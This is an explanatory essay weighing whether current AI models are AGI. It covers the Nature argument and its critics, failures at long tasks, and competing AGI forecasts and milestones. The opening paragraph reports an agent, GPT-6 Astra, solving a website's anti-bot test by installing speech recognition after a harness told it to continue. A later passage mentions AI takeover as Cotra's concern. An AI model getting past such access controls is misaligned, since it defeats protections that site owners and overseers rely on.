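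Some failures come from neither missing ability nor missing equipment. In three harnesses, GPT-6 Astra met a test designed to keep automated programs off a website, stopped, and asked the user to complete it. Two of the harnesses ended the run there with a score of zero. The third automatically told it to continue, and Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and got full marks. Astra therefore had the ability, and the equipment in all three harnesses was sufficient. It scored zero in two of them because it handed the decision back to a person, as many employers would prefer it to do.

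## From the evidence to a verdict: the arguments for yes and for no

Deciding whether current models are AGI requires an argument about which failures matter, as well as evidence of where and why agents fail. In February 2026 *Nature* published the most careful argument so far that AGI has arrived, by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Many people responded, but few asked whether a system that often fails at long jobs can still be generally intelligent.

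### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from an informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The paper refines this definition with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

1. People have general intelligence.
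2. General intelligence requires sufficient breadth, meaning abilities in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or abilities beyond any person's.
3. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
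4. The evidence comes in three levels, and current language models meet the first two.
5. The best explanation of this evidence is that the models have general intelligence.

Some people, including Alison Gopnik, reject the first premise because they think that nobody has general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors mention this view but set it aside.

Johnson, describing the work for the University of California San Diego, explains the three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's imitation game. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The second is expert performance: gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Few people ever reach this level, so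 requiring it would mean denying general intelligence to almost everyone.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor diagnoses measles from a rash and a fever. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how much worse the rival explanations are. Chen and colleagues consider it strong enough to speak of "AGI of a high degree".

### Ten objections and their replies

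Much of the comment consists of replies to ten objections, seven of which need only a line each here.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine patterns from their training text, like parrots | They solve new problems, which a parrot could not |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only takes the ability to say what would happen if circumstances differed |
| They understand only words | Patterns in human language encode much of the structure of reality |
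| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They have no sense of self | People happen to have one, but intelligence doesn't depend on it |
| They bring too little economic benefit | Profit is a possible result of intelligence and not a part of it |
| Their intelligence is alien | Intelligence need not follow the human pattern |

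Philosophers and other readers of the blog Leiter Reports debated the parrot objection in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Several held that models only interpolate between cases they have seen and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Another reader replied that this distinction hardly works for data with very many dimensions. By a rough calculation, a new case falls within the range of 100 earlier ones about 98% of the time on a single measure. With 1,000 independent measures, the chance that it does so on all of them is about two in a billion, so almost anything new counts as extrapolation. Those who make the parrot objection therefore need to say more clearly what a parrot can't do.

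The objection from agency is that models don't form goals of their own or act unprompted. Chen and his co-authors agree that they don't but deny that this matters. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner, who stresses that he is no expert, calls this far too quick. He considers it a respectable view that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them, and writes that Chen and his co-authors merely assume this view is wrong when they make the comparison.

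But the reply deals with only one part of agency, starting work without being told to. An employee who does nothing until her manager gives her an assignment may be perfectly intelligent. Agency also includes carrying an assignment through, and the trials with shops and research projects raise doubts about whether models can do that.

Critics also point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that evolution gave children a head start before they had any experience, and that the speed of learning is a poor guide to the level reached. A chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that the disparity is too large for this. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns while a model just accumulates data. A reader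 of Leiter Reports compares the models to a projectile from a huge cannon whose owners point to its path and claim to have achieved flight. He would compare machines with people given equal energy and space.

The chess example is a good reply to anyone who judges a finished skill, since how long the master studied makes no difference to the opponent. It doesn't answer Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It also leaves out learning after training. Both chess masters keep learning from the games they play, but a released model normally doesn't. On a three-month job, the problem is that the model may learn nothing lasting from the first month, not that it learned slowly in the past.

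Those who argue that current models are AGI reply that hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and biases that they often assert confidently. The comparison with people refutes the claim that a generally intelligent system never makes things up. Freschi answers that a model that makes something up has picked the wrong statistical association, so its mistakes can be very different from a person's. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can roughly describe the limits of her knowledge, but nobody can predict where a model will go wrong.

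None of the ten objections is about finishing work that takes days. The closest the argument comes is a remark, which Johnson reports, that industry leaders ask more of machines than of any individual when they demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. That is a fair point about those demands, but we do expect individuals to be able to organise a bathroom renovation. The evidence at the first two levels also comes mostly from episodes that last only hours, such as a conversation or an exam. The main exceptions are scientific results that models helped to produce, but mathematicians and experimenters kept those projects going.

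Chen and his co-authors could say that requiring long work is part of requiring mastery of every task, which they don't do. But in every field, a large part of what skilled adults do takes longer than a day, so long work isn't a separate subject like chemistry or Portuguese. A reader can accept all ten replies and still doubt the fourth premise, because models may have sufficient depth only in short tasks.

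### Is behaviour enough?

The critics from philosophy mostly attacked the third premise, that we should infer intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, left the same comment on both blogs. It described a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply beside each. A machine that only looked up these replies would pass any typed test, but Maudlin argued that nobody would call it intelligent and that the intelligence would belong to whoever wrote the table.

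Such a table could not exist. With a keyboard of 30 characters and conversations of 1,000 keystrokes, it would need about $10^{1477}$ entries, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size is irrelevant, because the example is meant to show that the right output doesn't guarantee intelligence. It does show that, and it is a good objection to the informal definition at the start of the comment in *Nature*, but a weaker one against an inference to the best explanation. A lookup table is never the best explanation of a real machine's behaviour, and a model's weights are far too few to store a reply to every conversation, so the model must compute most of its replies in some more compact way. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are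 unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's argument about origins is harder to answer. He says the fact that engineers built a machine, and that it never grew up or went to school, is evidence about what its performance means. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have spent years making objects that look like apples, and that the shop may stock them. Maudlin denies that his argument is prejudiced in favour of humans, since he would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

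His point fits what Melanie Mitchell said about the bar exam. An examiner who passes a lawyer infers much that the exam didn't test, such as that she can keep track of a case for a month, because people who can pass the exam can usually do that too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that skills in AI systems don't predict one another in this way. Krakauer's strong general factor suggests that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but it can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. So an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of stamina in a model than in a teenager. A system's origins matter less when someone has tested the ability directly, for example by watching it run a shop well for a year, because little is then left to infer.

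*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* by Vannacci (2026), offers a rival explanation for the models' behaviour, namely the known mechanism that generates their text. He would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that this mechanism could not fully explain what it does. By that standard, people would not count as intelligent if neuroscience could fully explain what they do in terms of cells and signals. It is also unclear how well anyone understands the mechanism. Engineers know how a model is put together, but Bergen told Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

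The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He finds the definition circular, since "cognitive" tasks are usually those that require intelligence. He also thinks that no evidence could show that a computer thinks, because computers process symbols without regard to their meaning and so can only simulate thought, as stage magicians, however skilled, can only simulate magic. The analogy works better for understanding than for work, since a proof that passes a formal checker is a real proof, whoever or whatever produced it. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the whole dispute to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Readers who reject that theory will reject the third premise of the argument in *Nature*.

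Maudlin's table and Feser's magician don't help determine whether long work matters. If a machine ran a company for ten years without a mistake, Feser would still call it a simulation. Time horizons are irrelevant to such a view, so people who hold it shouldn't cite them as support.

### Benchmarks and the meaning of the word

In another reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of mistaking success on benchmarks for general intelligence, and of weakening the meaning of AGI to make their claim true.

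They point out that people have gamed the Turing test before. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. They also cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which two researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The same behaviour can come from very different processes, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

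Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings, even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. This is more relevant to long tasks than the pigeons are, because an agent that doesn't notice when its evidence is thin has no reason to check it before basing later steps on it.

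Some of the other evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast and depends on how fast firms adopt the technology. They play down the models' mathematics as the quick recombination of known techniques on neglected problems, but OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, if it holds up, would not fit that description. They also object, in half a sentence and without citing a test, that models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning" and depend on people to set, evaluate and correct their tasks. The *Nature* comment leaves out this objection.

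They appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, and that definition supports part of their case because it requires success across a wide range of environments. But its formula adds up rewards regardless of how the agent earns them, so a pigeon, a person and a lookup table with the same rewards would be equally intelligent. The definition therefore doesn't support requiring the right mechanism as well.

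Daniel Story, writing at Daily Nous after what he says was a quick reading, found a more precise problem with the definition. The comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, the comment replies that this demand shows a bias towards humans, and that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story answers that perhaps we would, but the alien still couldn't do almost all the tasks that a human can, and the comment's own definition made humans the standard. *Turing cycles* describes a related slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests to many readers something well beyond ordinary human ability.

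Chen and colleagues have a partial defence, because they call the definition an informal starting point, which they refine using clear cases. But the refinement changes the result for long work. Planning a wedding, supervising a thesis and running a department for a year are all among "almost all cognitive tasks", but "sufficient breadth and depth" may not include any of them. The argument is much stronger for the second formulation, but most readers take away the first.

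### Two simpler arguments for yes

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached a yes from fewer premises. They argued that earlier systems were narrow because each did only what it was built to do, while language models did many other things as well and were therefore general, however clumsy. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* also argues, more cautiously, that models are broadly capable, that in this sense AGI "may already be here", and that "we just keep shifting the goalposts".

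This argument is hard to refute as an account of what "general" once meant. But, as Morris and colleagues objected, it sets no level of performance. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes by METR's figures. If GPT-4 was AGI, then a system can be AGI and still fail at most tasks that take a person an hour, and an employer learns almost nothing from hearing that AGI has arrived. Failure at long tasks can't count against the argument, because the argument doesn't require success at them.

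The February post on LessWrong, *AGI is Here*, uses a more demanding definition. Its author tries to recall what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2, and lists four abilities: to think, including in novel ways; to plan; to achieve goals, including subgoals it sets itself; and to be "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He calls a system with these abilities minimum viable AGI, meaning that it is just general enough to make the label reasonable. He expressly leaves out things many people include in the term, such as continual learning, full perception and a robot body.

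The word "attempt" is important in his list because an agent can fail at a task and still satisfy the fourth condition. Luna attempted to run a shop, and the research agents attempted to write publishable papers. Both failed, but their attempts would count as meaningful because they understood the goal and took sensible steps towards it. Hindsight may also distort the answer when someone who has spent two weeks with an impressive new model asks what they would have said eight years earlier.

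Commenters on the post raised the missing conditions. One wrote that the author uses the models mainly for code, which developers most deliberately designed them to handle, and that they are much less competent elsewhere. Another thought that a system which needs outside help after about 12 hours' worth of human work is nowhere near the thresholds that matter, such as replacing an office worker. A third granted that the models had a nearly complete set of skills but suggested that "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops" was a better example of what they lacked than making a sandwich. A fourth complained that the author gave no examples for his first three conditions. The author replied that he assumed his readers also used the models and would either reach the same conclusions or disagree. He later told another commenter that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument about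 what counts as AGI.

One commenter, borrowing a comparison from Toby Ord, likened the arrival of AGI to hikers walking into a cloud on a mountain. They see the first wisps of mist, and later they can hardly see each other, but no single step took them into the cloud. This is a good reason not to look for the date on which AGI arrived, but it doesn't show that current models are AGI.

### Worse than almost everyone at something

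Todd reached the opposite verdict in the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. He called the models "impressively general, but not yet AGI". He argued that most prominent definitions require human-level performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the models do worse than almost all humans on some of them.

His list includes managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It also includes visual navigation, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, judging one's own confidence, and learning from experience over periods too long to fit in a context window, which he puts at about a week. He adds that the best models couldn't match children at the video game Pokémon, which takes several days but is much easier and better defined than most office jobs.

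This is the only main argument for either verdict in which long tasks are central, and it avoids the usual problem of which people to compare models with. Todd thinks specialists are the right standard, but his examples don't depend on that, because people without special training can hire a decorator. He doesn't need a theory of understanding either.

Parts of the list are out of date. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median tester, and Sumner's agents ported Bun in eleven days, though a human engineer watched over them. The item about long projects needs qualifying, because models can now complete some of them when the goal is exact and the feedback is quick. The experience of Luna and Mona suggests that Todd is still right about projects that depend on unreliable people, such as a decorator who doesn't come on the day he promised. Nobody has confirmed this with a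 trial in which a few hundred ordinary adults and a few hundred agents each arrange a real renovation.

Todd infers from several failures that the models fall short of "almost all tasks", but a definition with "almost" or "most" in it permits some failures. He would have to show that the exceptions are too many or too important. That is plausible for long tasks, since so many jobs consist of them, but not for Pokémon.

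### Does failure at long work disqualify a system?

The argument for no has two premises. The first is that general intelligence includes the ability to complete the long tasks that ordinary adults manage. The second is that current models fail at those tasks far more often than ordinary adults do. Three imaginary cases raise doubts about the first premise and about parts of the argument for yes.

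David Duffy, at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that leaves people unable to keep new memories and often inclined to fill the gaps with invented ones. He doesn't think such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. Suppose an accountant develops the syndrome. She still speaks three languages, plays good chess and can explain depreciation, but she can't do a three-week audit because each morning she has forgotten the day before. Few people would say she lacks general intelligence.

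If that is right, the first premise of the argument for no is false as it stands, because a being can have general intelligence and still be unable to do long tasks. The case is quite similar to that of a language model, which also has a great store of knowledge from before a certain date and adds nothing lasting to it afterwards.

A critic can reply that we credit the accountant with general intelligence because of the fifty years before her illness, when she learned her profession on the job and carried projects through. The illness took away one part of an ability she had already shown, and no model has such a past. This reply has some force, but it makes general intelligence depend on what someone did in the past. If a child were born with the same disorder and still somehow learned to talk, calculate and play chess, we would probably call her intelligent too.

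The case also raises a question that a reader put to Leiter Reports about what "it" refers to when we ask whether "it" is intelligent. The accountant is the same person each day, but only a harness connects Monday's run of a model to Tuesday's. If the system is a single run, long work is beyond it almost by definition. If the system includes the notes and all the later runs that read them, the Bun port counts as its work, and the comparison should be with an accountant who also keeps detailed notes.

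**A brilliant but unreliable worker.** An architect produces superb designs, but about half of them lack something essential, such as stairs. Her employer might dismiss her, but not for lacking general intelligence. So a high failure rate isn't enough to justify a no either. This agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who expect in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors few humans would make. On their view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and no single scale measures it. Neither an odd failure nor an excellent result on one kind of test is therefore enough to show whether a system has it.

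Chilson and Schwitzgebel's principle applies better to missing stairs, isolated oddities such as failing to count the letters in a word, than to long work as a whole. A system that failed at most jobs that last for weeks and give unclear feedback would be unable to achieve a large share of the goals that people pursue, and by their definition a system that can achieve fewer goals is less general. They don't say how much less, because they think any exact weighting would be arbitrary.

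The example of the architect also casts doubt on the third premise of the argument in *Nature*, that we should draw the same conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose that she and a model each do ten projects and get five wrong, and that checking a project thoroughly takes eight hours. If the architect was unsure only about the five she got wrong, a colleague can check those in 40 hours. If the model is equally confident about all ten, he has to check them all, which takes 80. Their success rates are identical, but the architect's employer can use her knowledge of where she might be wrong. She can use it too on a long job, by going back to a doubtful step before she continues. People get through long projects despite making mistakes because they notice enough of them in time. Counting successes on short tasks doesn't test this ability, so the same score may justify a more generous conclusion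 about her than about the model.

Chen and colleagues use the example of an oracle that only answers questions to show that a system can be intelligent without starting anything. Most people would agree that such an oracle was intelligent if its answers were always right. Yet it would never finish a long job, because it would never begin one, so the first premise of the argument for no seems to fail here too.

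But a shopkeeper could run her shop by telling the oracle each hour what has happened, asking what to do next, and doing what it answers. If its answers are accurate, the shop prospers. She needs no business sense, and a simple program could take over her part by reporting events, asking the question and carrying out the reply. That program would be a harness, and together with the oracle it would be an agent. An accurate oracle can therefore do long tasks once somebody puts it in a loop.

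Developers have put language models in such loops. In one case a model priced a $25 book at $48, and in another a model writing a research paper abandoned its question after a few small experiments. Luna already had a goal, but it made some bad decisions about what to do next. The comparison with Delphi therefore answers the objection that models lack initiative, but it doesn't change the evidence from long tasks. That evidence counts against the fourth premise of the argument in *Nature*, because it suggests that the models' practical reasoning has less depth than their exam results imply.

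The remaining defence is that the shopkeeper may not tell the oracle everything it needs. An oracle without a memory has only the information she gives it, so if she leaves out the attendance policy, the oracle isn't to blame for forgetting it. Some of Luna's mistakes may have happened this way. The mistake about the book's price probably didn't, because a shopkeeper who asks what to charge for a $25 book has already given the oracle all the information it needs.

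## Using the term in forecasts

People who conclude that current models are not AGI usually expect later models to be, and many give a date. In late 2026, the prominent dates ranged from 2027 to 2050. Forecasters gave different dates partly because they disagreed about how fast AI was improving and partly because they were predicting different events.

### Four targets and their criteria

The forecasting platform Metaculus, where anyone can submit a prediction, has two long-running questions on the subject. The older one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), used to have a grander name. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A single system has to:

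- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots that was held in text only;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to (in "the piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but with "narrow" it is the door);
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
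- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", for example able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, so that developers can't just combine four specialised programs. A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice take a vote.

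Models that win olympiad medals can easily do the mathematics. But the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the question's limit. A system could therefore fail this question even if it had all the abilities the question is meant to test.

In late October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027, and half of the probability lay between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The question resolves to the day a qualifying system first became public, even if the ruling comes later. Since 23 September had already passed, the forecasters gave roughly a one-in-four chance that such a system was already public. Part of the forecast is therefore a judgement about current models, although some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts.

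Metaculus's other question, on the first "general AI system", has criteria that are much harder to meet. The first, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also average 90% on a large exam, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. With suitable robot hands, it must also assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions. The median forecast is 8 November 2030.

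The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

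The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the term "AGI" in its main forecasts. It instead forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date for it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Target | Newest median | Range | Condition |
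|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 (middle 50%) | None |
| General AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (middle 50%) | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 (experts) | – | It arrives before 2100 |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (middle 80%) | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
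| Automated coder (Halstead) | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (middle 80%) | Same |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (middle 80%) | Same |

The conditions affect the comparison as much as the criteria do. An 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, means about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050. The automated coder forecast assumes that governments and companies don't slow development down. If they do, the real date will be later, but the forecast won't have been wrong.

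### One system, four conclusions

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model in March 2028 that meets all the criteria for weakly general AI. It also passes the two-hour conversation, the exam and the programming test. But when engineers connect it to robot hands, it fits the Ferrari's rear axle the wrong way round and can't work out why the wheels jam. The company's managers value the model but would rather give it up than lose their software engineers.

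A forecast of September 2027 for weakly general AI was about six months too early. The question about general AI is still open, and how its forecasters should respond depends on which criterion they expected to be met last. Those who expected the conversation criterion to take until 2035 should choose a much earlier date, but those who were already waiting for the robot criterion have learned little.

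A member of the institute's panel shouldn't count the axle against the model, because the panel's definition leaves out physical occupations. But he shouldn't make his forecast date much earlier, since passing these tests doesn't show that a model is better than nine tax lawyers out of ten. Lifland and his co-authors can say that the automated coder hasn't arrived, whatever the model scored in the exam. Two newspapers could disagree about whether AGI is here because each relied on a different Metaculus question.

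These targets could also arrive in a different order from their median dates. A model that writes all of a company's software but identifies itself as a machine when asked would be an automated coder but fail both Turing tests. A model that outperforms top professionals in every office job but can't use a screwdriver would meet the institute's definition but not the criteria in the question about general AI, even though the panel's date is about twenty years later.

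### Disagreement over the word and over progress

Asking the same forecasters about different definitions of AGI would show how much the definition matters. The two Metaculus questions come close to this, since each has attracted nearly 2,000 forecasters from the same community, though not exactly the same people. The two median forecasts are three years and two months apart.

The automated coder allows the opposite comparison, because three people are forecasting the same event. Their medians differ by up to 26 months, and none of that difference comes from the definition. They disagree far more about how late the coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that it arrives after April 2030, while Lifland gives the same chance that it arrives after October 2070.

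A simple model in the August update shows where such differences come from. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U_{AC}$ the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and $d$ the time the excess takes to double, the waiting time is

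$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. The present uplift is disputed. The geometric mean in an April survey of Anthropic staff was 4, which gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, gives spring 2030. Forecasters can be two and a half years apart because they disagree about how useful AI is to programmers now.

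The group used to rely only on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the same target and changed only his estimate of how capable a model must be to reach it. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so such estimates won't become easier soon.

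In November the group moved its dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over all of an AI company's research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's earlier median for this was around 2030. The August dates for the automated coder are the newest published, but they are probably later than Lifland and Halstead would now give, because an AI that can replace researchers can presumably replace their programmers too.

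This change of about three years came from new evidence, while the definition stayed the same. It is nearly as large as the difference between the two Metaculus questions. The evidence is also open to challenge. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, who gives a 16-minute horizon for real work at OpenAI, is far more sceptical. They could all disagree about 2027 even if they agreed on every definition.

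The institute's panel is the hardest to compare with the others. Its target, members, condition and survey date all differ from those of Metaculus, and the survey took place months before GPT-6 Astra came out. To learn how much of the twenty-year gap comes from the definition, someone would have to ask the panel when an AI will assemble the toy Ferrari, or ask the Metaculus forecasters about the 90th-percentile professional.

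Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. This gives some reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but not a strong one, because forecasters can be wrong about the next 18 months and right about how long the last few professions will take. Company leaders may also have aims other than accuracy when they name a date. According to Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis, who has moved his own forecast for AGI to 2028 or 2029, acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

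### Milestones proposed as replacements

Several writers would rather drop the term and forecast something else. Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes that this includes systems that are brilliant at science but can't do most other jobs, but he objects that it doesn't say what kind of system would have such an effect. "Transformative AI" is also hard to use in a forecasting question, because people might need decades to agree that a change was that large.

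The AI Futures Project has its own series of milestones but still sometimes uses the term "AGI". The milestones include, in order, the automated coder, the superhuman researcher, an AI researcher that is ahead of the best human one by twice the gap between the best and the median, the "top-expert-dominating AI", and superintelligence. The top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that it will exist before 2028. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that this milestone was what they meant by "AGI" in a chart of their own past forecasts.

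These milestones concentrate on AI research and don't cover work such as nursing or plumbing. The first two also depend on whether a company would rather lose its AI than all its engineers or researchers. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have to infer the answer from how much the company's work speeds up. The same problem affects a variant Todd mentions for AI research, in which progress would slow down more without the AI than without the human researchers.

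In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes forecasting something much more concrete, a self-sufficient AI population. She means AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually invent new technology when materials ran short. At the start of 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

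Whether Cotra's milestone arrives depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to maintain power stations might still not survive without people if they had kept doing that work by hand. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her. The drawback is that AI could take over most office work, or even seize control of the world with human helpers, years before it reached the milestone. Cotra chose this milestone because her work concerns AI takeover, and an employer would want a different one.

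The "drop-in remote worker" is a more useful milestone for an employer. The phrase comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and means an AI that a company can hire for almost any job done from home, including scientific research. Todd adds that it should cost no more than a skilled person. The milestone leaves out physical jobs, and "almost any" is as vague as it is in definitions of AGI. It mainly replaces an argument about intelligence with one about hiring, which is easier to settle because companies keep records of whom they employ.

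Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoided general definitions altogether. Their bet is about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write short biographies without inventing facts;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
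6. produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar;
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Three of these ten tasks require prize-winning work, and Brundage needs eight to win the bet, so a system must do at least one thing that very few people ever achieve. This makes the bet a poor test of ordinary human ability. The bet also leaves out running a project, working with other people and learning a job over several months. The Bun port produced half a million lines, but it wouldn't count for the sixth task because the agents translated an existing program. The judges may have to guess about the ninth task, since scientists often need years to recognise which discoveries mattered.

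### Should forecasters keep the term?

The best-known alternatives are much less familiar than "AGI". Todd notes that nearly all online searches are for "AI" or "AGI" and that "transformative AI" never caught on. But "AGI" is less widely understood than people in the field may assume. By his figures, only about 70% of attendees at the largest AI conference and about 10% of the public knew what the letters stand for.

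Old forecasts are a better reason to keep the term. Finding out whether expectations have changed since 2020 requires a question that people have been answering since then. In February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was July 2032, and it is now November 2030. For weakly general AI it was October 2027, and after moving in both directions it is September 2027. The difference suggests that progress has made forecasters more optimistic about the harder target, while the easier one may be delayed until someone has a system play Montezuma's Revenge under the required conditions. However, these comparisons are possible because the criteria stayed the same, and the series continued even after Metaculus renamed the older question.

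A broad target also makes it harder to pick only the milestones that turn out well. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. A company free to pick its milestone afterwards could announce that AI had mastered monitoring training runs. If it had promised AGI, people would ask about the other tasks.

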